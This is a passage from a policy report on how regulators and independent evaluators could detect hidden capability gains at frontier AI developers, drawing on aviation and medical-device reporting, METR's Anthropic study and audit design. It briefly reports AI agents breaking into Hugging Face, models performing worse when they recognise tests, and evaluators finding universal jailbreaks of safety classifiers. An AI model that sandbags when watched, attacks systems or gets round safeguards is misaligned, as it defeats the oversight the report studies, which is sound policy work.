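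NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some led to small improvements. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. The reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented, and the program itself calls the number "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

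The number of unreported incidents is also unknown. In the early 2000s, NASA interviewed about 24,000 pilots for a separate survey. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the survey had found at least twice as many bird strikes and near collisions as other government monitoring systems. The National Research Council later criticised the survey's methods, so the true gap may be smaller. NASA, which pilots trust with confidential reports, had at first refused to release the results because they could damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' business, it said.

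### Compulsory reports on medical devices

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days, about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, many times more than NASA receives about aviation.

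The record may be incomplete despite the large number of reports. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Only manufacturers had to report problems then. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so the estimate is a poor guide to reporting today.

Late reports are still common. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers sent about 71% of them within 30 days and about 9% after more than six months. Many of the others couldn't be judged because dates were missing.

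A legal duty to report is also of little use if nobody recognises an event as reportable. The power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts up tissue inside the body, can spread a hidden cancer. According to a 2017 review by the same congressional auditors, American surgeons had used it for about two decades before the FDA received its first report of this, in December 2013. Doctors had already described the danger in medical journals. In 2014 the FDA warned against using the device on most women with fibroids, which are common benign growths.

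Confidential reporting also hid safety problems from doctors. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019) revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers report to a database that the public could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of problems with surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA closed the hidden programme in 2019, released the old reports, and tightened its rules for staplers in 2021.

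California's confidential summaries of internal risk could leave the public just as uninformed. Aviation's system is also confidential, but it hides the identity of the person reporting and publishes much of what they say.

Pilots report their own mistakes in return for immunity, while device manufacturers report problems that could lead to lawsuits and lost sales, so the two records don't prove that voluntary reporting works better than compulsory reporting. An AI law could use both methods by requiring companies to report serious incidents and letting employees send confidential reports of smaller ones to a body that cannot punish them.

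### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all these cases, people outside the company could measure the harm or see its effects. An engineer can sample a factory's wastewater, and investigators can examine a crashed aircraft. A model that makes a developer's research twice as fast may have no effects that outsiders can see or measure.

Pollution also has a legal limit, and Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because an honest audit exposed them to severe penalties. No law sets a maximum capability for an AI model, so an honest report of a capability gain would usually lead to no penalty. The report could still allow people to prepare, but it would give the developer less reason to change what it does than the factories had.

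Removing names from incident reports protects pilots better than it would protect AI staff. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so it is hard to trace any one report to its author. Only a small group may know about an unreleased AI model, so a report about it would be easier to trace.

The shortage of qualified AI auditors also weakens random assignment. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only three organisations could properly test a frontier model, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the one it preferred. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputations, but add that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business,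 and these would suit AI audits.

There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment by comparing groups of companies. Regulators could instead randomise within each company, choosing at random which internal models to test, when to test them and which team to send, and then compare the results over several years. They would need a complete list of the models each company had trained. Inspectors in Gujarat knew where the factories were, but a developer could leave its strongest model off the list.

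## What independent evaluators can detect

Independent evaluators can test only what a developer gives them access to, though that access is sometimes extensive. METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, had staff working inside the company from August to October 2026, with access to employees and to internal models' test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

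### How an outside evaluation works

The developer usually chooses which model evaluators test, and a version saved early in training can be much weaker than the final one. Outsiders tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much better. Some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had correctly read scores from the early version.

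The developer and the evaluator then agree on what the evaluator can access. The version that customers use often refuses to help with hacking or weapons, so testing it may measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability. Evaluators therefore prefer a version with few safeguards. They also ask to see the model's written reasoning, which can show why it failed a task.

Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. More computing power, better tools and better instructions all help. The number of attempts matters too. Some benchmarks count only one attempt at each task, while others count a success if any of 12 attempts works. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 20% on the first kind of benchmark and 93% (1 − 0.8^12) on the second.

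Evaluators interpret a score by comparing it with something else, such as the performance of earlier models or the time a skilled person would need. Even a high score can mislead. METR's *Notes* describe a check of code that AI agents had written for a well-known programming benchmark. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it.

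An evaluator's contract with the company determines who may publish what. In its study of Anthropic, METR had to let the company redact any non-public information. But METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

### Government tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well Mythos Preview could hack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions of this test, which no model could complete before April 2025.

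The second kind is closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network, and the model has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The results may also understate the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended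 system.

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. But Epoch AI notes that AISI later reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed. AISI had probably used the early version the first time. If a developer gave evaluators only an early version, the evaluators could publish an accurate report and still miss a major gain.

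### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published its review on June 11, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch distinguished between finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit to take advantage of a known flaw, two skills that people often confuse.

For exploits, Epoch AI put the scores from about 15 benchmarks on a single scale to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

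The difference had been hard to see at first because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests. It was clearer on newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym. The highest achievable score on a test can also be uncertain. ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators think only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that its results held when it used other values from 50% upwards.

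The evidence on the model's ability to find flaws was weaker, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to measure it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to secure important software, so people may just have been searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

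Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to write exploits was real, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This is a good example of outsiders using public information to estimate the size of a gain and reject part of the hype. However, many of the scores came from the developers' own reports, and Epoch AI's review confirmed a gain that Anthropic had announced before anyone outside could measure it.

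### Whether public benchmarks foretold the Hugging Face attack

ExploitGym was also the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July when they broke into Hugging Face. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a study published by Epoch AI, concludes that the attack probably did not require more hacking skill than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have.

Someone who followed the public benchmarks could therefore have predicted that AI agents would soon be able to carry out such an attack, but not that the main attacker would be what OpenAI called an "internal-only research model prototype", because they did not know it existed.

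The answer also makes the attack weaker evidence of a hidden capability gain. But benchmarks are an imperfect guide, since they usually score one agent on one task, and hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

### What each level of access can reveal

Public models give a minimum estimate of what a developer can do, because its best internal model is presumably at least as good as its best public one. METR regularly tests public models for skills that matter in AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these skills were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

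For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside a company had the ability, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm. Each company received a private version of the report and could decide which non-public evidence METR published.

| Access | Example | Hidden gains it could reveal | What it would still miss |
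|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Epoch AI's review | Abilities that the developer overlooked or played down | All unreleased models |
| A model before general release | AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | A large gain before most customers can use it | Models that the company keeps for itself |
| The same model with few safeguards and visible reasoning | The access that the EU's code of practice describes | Abilities that safeguards or poor elicitation conceal | Models that the company keeps for itself |
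| Internal models | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | The size of the release gap | Any model that the developer leaves out |
| Training records and interviews with staff | METR's study of Anthropic | Faster progress, gains in unfinished models, and signs of a missing model | Anything that both the records and the staff leave out |

Deep access helps expose a hidden capability gain only if evaluators look for one. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. Like David Rein's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, this work tested safeguards, not how capable the companies'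 best models were.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most relevant evaluation so far, because it used internal models and records to study a gain that outsiders could not measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held around 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

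METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

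The qualification about well-specified tasks matters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was less sure that higher benchmark scores meant equally fast progress in everyday work.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Newer internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

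The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, replies that the change is visible in public scores alone. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from making the same change a year later. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. Nostalgebraist and METR disagree mostly about the cause. Both accept that Anthropic sped up, and outsiders could have seen at least part of that without special access.

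Access revealed more about what Anthropic believed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

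The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubled rate of progress as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The outside evaluation exposed something that the public report had left out, but it did so nearly four months after the July date that the report covered, and only because Anthropic had let the evaluators read the private version.

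### What OpenAI's training data showed

Evaluators can sometimes learn about a capability gain from a single series of numbers, such as measurements of a model's loss. Loss measures how well the model has learned to predict text in pretraining. If the model gives probability p to the fragment of text that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln(p). Lower is better, and a confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero.

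In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

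These numbers are easier to understand as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, if the loss is measured with natural logarithms. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year at the old rate and falls by about 14% a year at the new one.

OpenAI also published the loss for an internal model. Cotra and Denain plotted it on their chart but left it out of the calculation, so the acceleration they measured does not depend on an unreleased model. Readers can compare the internal model with the trend to see whether OpenAI is ahead of the models it sells. Few other published numbers allow this comparison.

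A sharp fall in loss does not show what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast rate is a temporary catch-up. The steep trend covers only about nine months of data, too little to rule this out yet.

Loss also doesn't capture capability gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. A company could therefore publish an accurate, flat loss curve while its best model was becoming much stronger.

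OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to set shared limits based on loss, with each promising not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's concerns was that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

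*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the disclosed figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A major competitor published similar figures within weeks, which suggests that disclosure can encourage more disclosure as well as more racing. The main weakness of the figures is that outsiders cannot check them, because OpenAI measured its losses on private code. Losses measured on different texts also cannot be compared. An evaluator with access to the models could solve both problems by testing every company's models on the same secret sample.

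### How often evaluators need to test

A thorough evaluation can still come too late. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months across recent models.

If evaluators test every t months, the time horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(t ÷ 3.5) before the next test. Evaluation adds a further delay, which in METR's study of Anthropic was about 12 weeks from the first day of work to publication. With that delay, the public's latest information is t months plus about 12 weeks old just before a new result appears. The last column includes this delay.

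| Time between tests | Largest gain between tests | Largest gain before the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10.8 times | 19 times |
| Six months | 3.3 times | 5.7 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

With yearly tests, a model that could complete one-hour tasks at the last evaluation might be able to complete tasks of nearly 11 hours by the next. With quarterly tests, it would reach less than two hours. Once testing is quarterly, publishing results faster helps more than testing more often. Cutting the publication delay from 12 weeks to two would reduce the task length the model could reach by the time results are published from 3.2 hours to about two. An evaluator could do this by publishing a few main scores first and the full analysis later.

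The calculation has some weaknesses. The rate comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so progress inside companies may now be faster. A time horizon ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Abilities also do not always grow smoothly. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was seven months ahead of the trend, and a jump of that size could easily happen between two tests.

A fixed timetable helps a company hide a stronger model, because the company can finish training it just after the evaluators leave. Surprise visits would prevent this, but if they were completely random and averaged one every three months, there would be a 37% chance of no visit in any given three months and a 14% chance of none in six. Choosing one random date in each quarter would be better, because the company could not predict the date and the gap between tests could never exceed six months.

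### What developers still control

Evaluators can miss evidence they are not shown. Even during a METR study that METR said had unprecedented access, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The split could have been useful evidence, since shifts in computing power are one clue to a model's strength.

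A model may also perform worse when it recognises that it is being tested, and METR reports that recent models are getting better at telling kinds of test apart.

Some restrictions on publication matter more than others. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what its report on GPT-5 had left out, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. The redactions in the Anthropic study were far more serious. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe them publicly. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, because the evidence for faster progress probably includes the methods that produced it, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement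 of evidence they cannot see.

METR also depends on the companies it evaluates. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

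Such conflicts will be common because the field is small. The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues notes that, since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of a later report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Three months later, Anthropic let METR's staff into the company for the longer study. But this evidence comes from one evaluator and one company that volunteered,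 and a developer with something to hide would probably choose a friendlier evaluator or none.

### Compulsory and promised audits

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. Kodama and Chen explain that under the code, a developer should normally hire independent evaluators for each new frontier model and give them adequate documents, computing power and staff. Evaluators may also need the model's reasoning, its internal activity and a version with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, which would let evaluators see a capability gain about a month before the public does.

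It is unclear whether the code covers internal models. Its timetable assumes that the developer will release the model, and the AI Act's exclusion for research models may apply to one that never goes on sale. Developers can also skip the outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A company that underestimated its new model, or pretended to, could use this exemption to avoid the evaluators most likely to correct it.

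Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. An auditor checking whether a company has followed its safety framework would examine internal models only where the framework covers them. The auditor might confirm that the company ran its promised tests on an internal model but not repeat any of them. Annual audits would also be slow, since the time horizon could grow almost elevenfold between them at the rate METR measured.

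California does not require an outside audit. Kodama and Chen note that a developer's published framework must describe how it engages with third parties, but the developer decides how much to promise. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and checking what companies say.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, sets the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. An audit of internal controls could cover how a company protects and monitors its unreleased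 models without measuring what those models can do. Whether the accord exposes hidden gains will depend on the companies' instructions to their auditors.

### How to make evaluation harder to evade

Choosing models at random would reduce the developer's control over what the evaluators see. Suppose a developer has five internal models and evaluators test two at random each quarter. The strongest model has a 40% chance of selection each time, so evaluators have an 87% chance (1 − 0.6^4) of testing it at least once in a year. Evaluators could check that the developer had listed all its models by comparing the list with records of computing power and asking staff which models they use.

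Continuous access would deal with the timing problem, because evaluators could work inside each company all year and run a short set of tests on every important new version. If each company needed as many people as METR sent to Anthropic, the six companies in the White House accord would need about 15 in total. That is affordable, though finding 15 qualified people without conflicts of interest could be difficult. Evaluators might also grow too friendly with company staff, so they should move between companies. Security is a stronger objection, because each evaluator would then know several companies' secrets and be a valuable target for spies.

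Companies will sometimes have good reasons to refuse access, and a rule could require them to publish those reasons. METR's terms with Anthropic already came close to this, because they led to a public table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. The same rule could apply when a company withholds a model or cancels part of a study. A refusal would prove nothing by itself, but officials could use it to decide where to look next.

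Regulators could also receive the full report even when the public does not. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence behind METR's findings. A law that gave a regulator every unredacted evaluation would work faster than a subpoena and treat all companies alike. Companies might then share less with evaluators to whom they grant access voluntarily, so the law would also have to guarantee a minimum level of access.

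The earlier deterrence example gives a rough idea of how effective evaluation would have to be. It assumed that evaluators had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden gain within a year. With a 33% chance that an insider reports the gain, and no incident, the company conceals it. Evaluators would need more than a 50% chance of exposing the gain to change that decision. Testing two of five listed models each quarter would be more than enough if the strongest model were certain to be listed. If there were only an even chance that the company had listed it, the evaluators' chance would fall to about 44%, and the company would still do better by concealing the gain.
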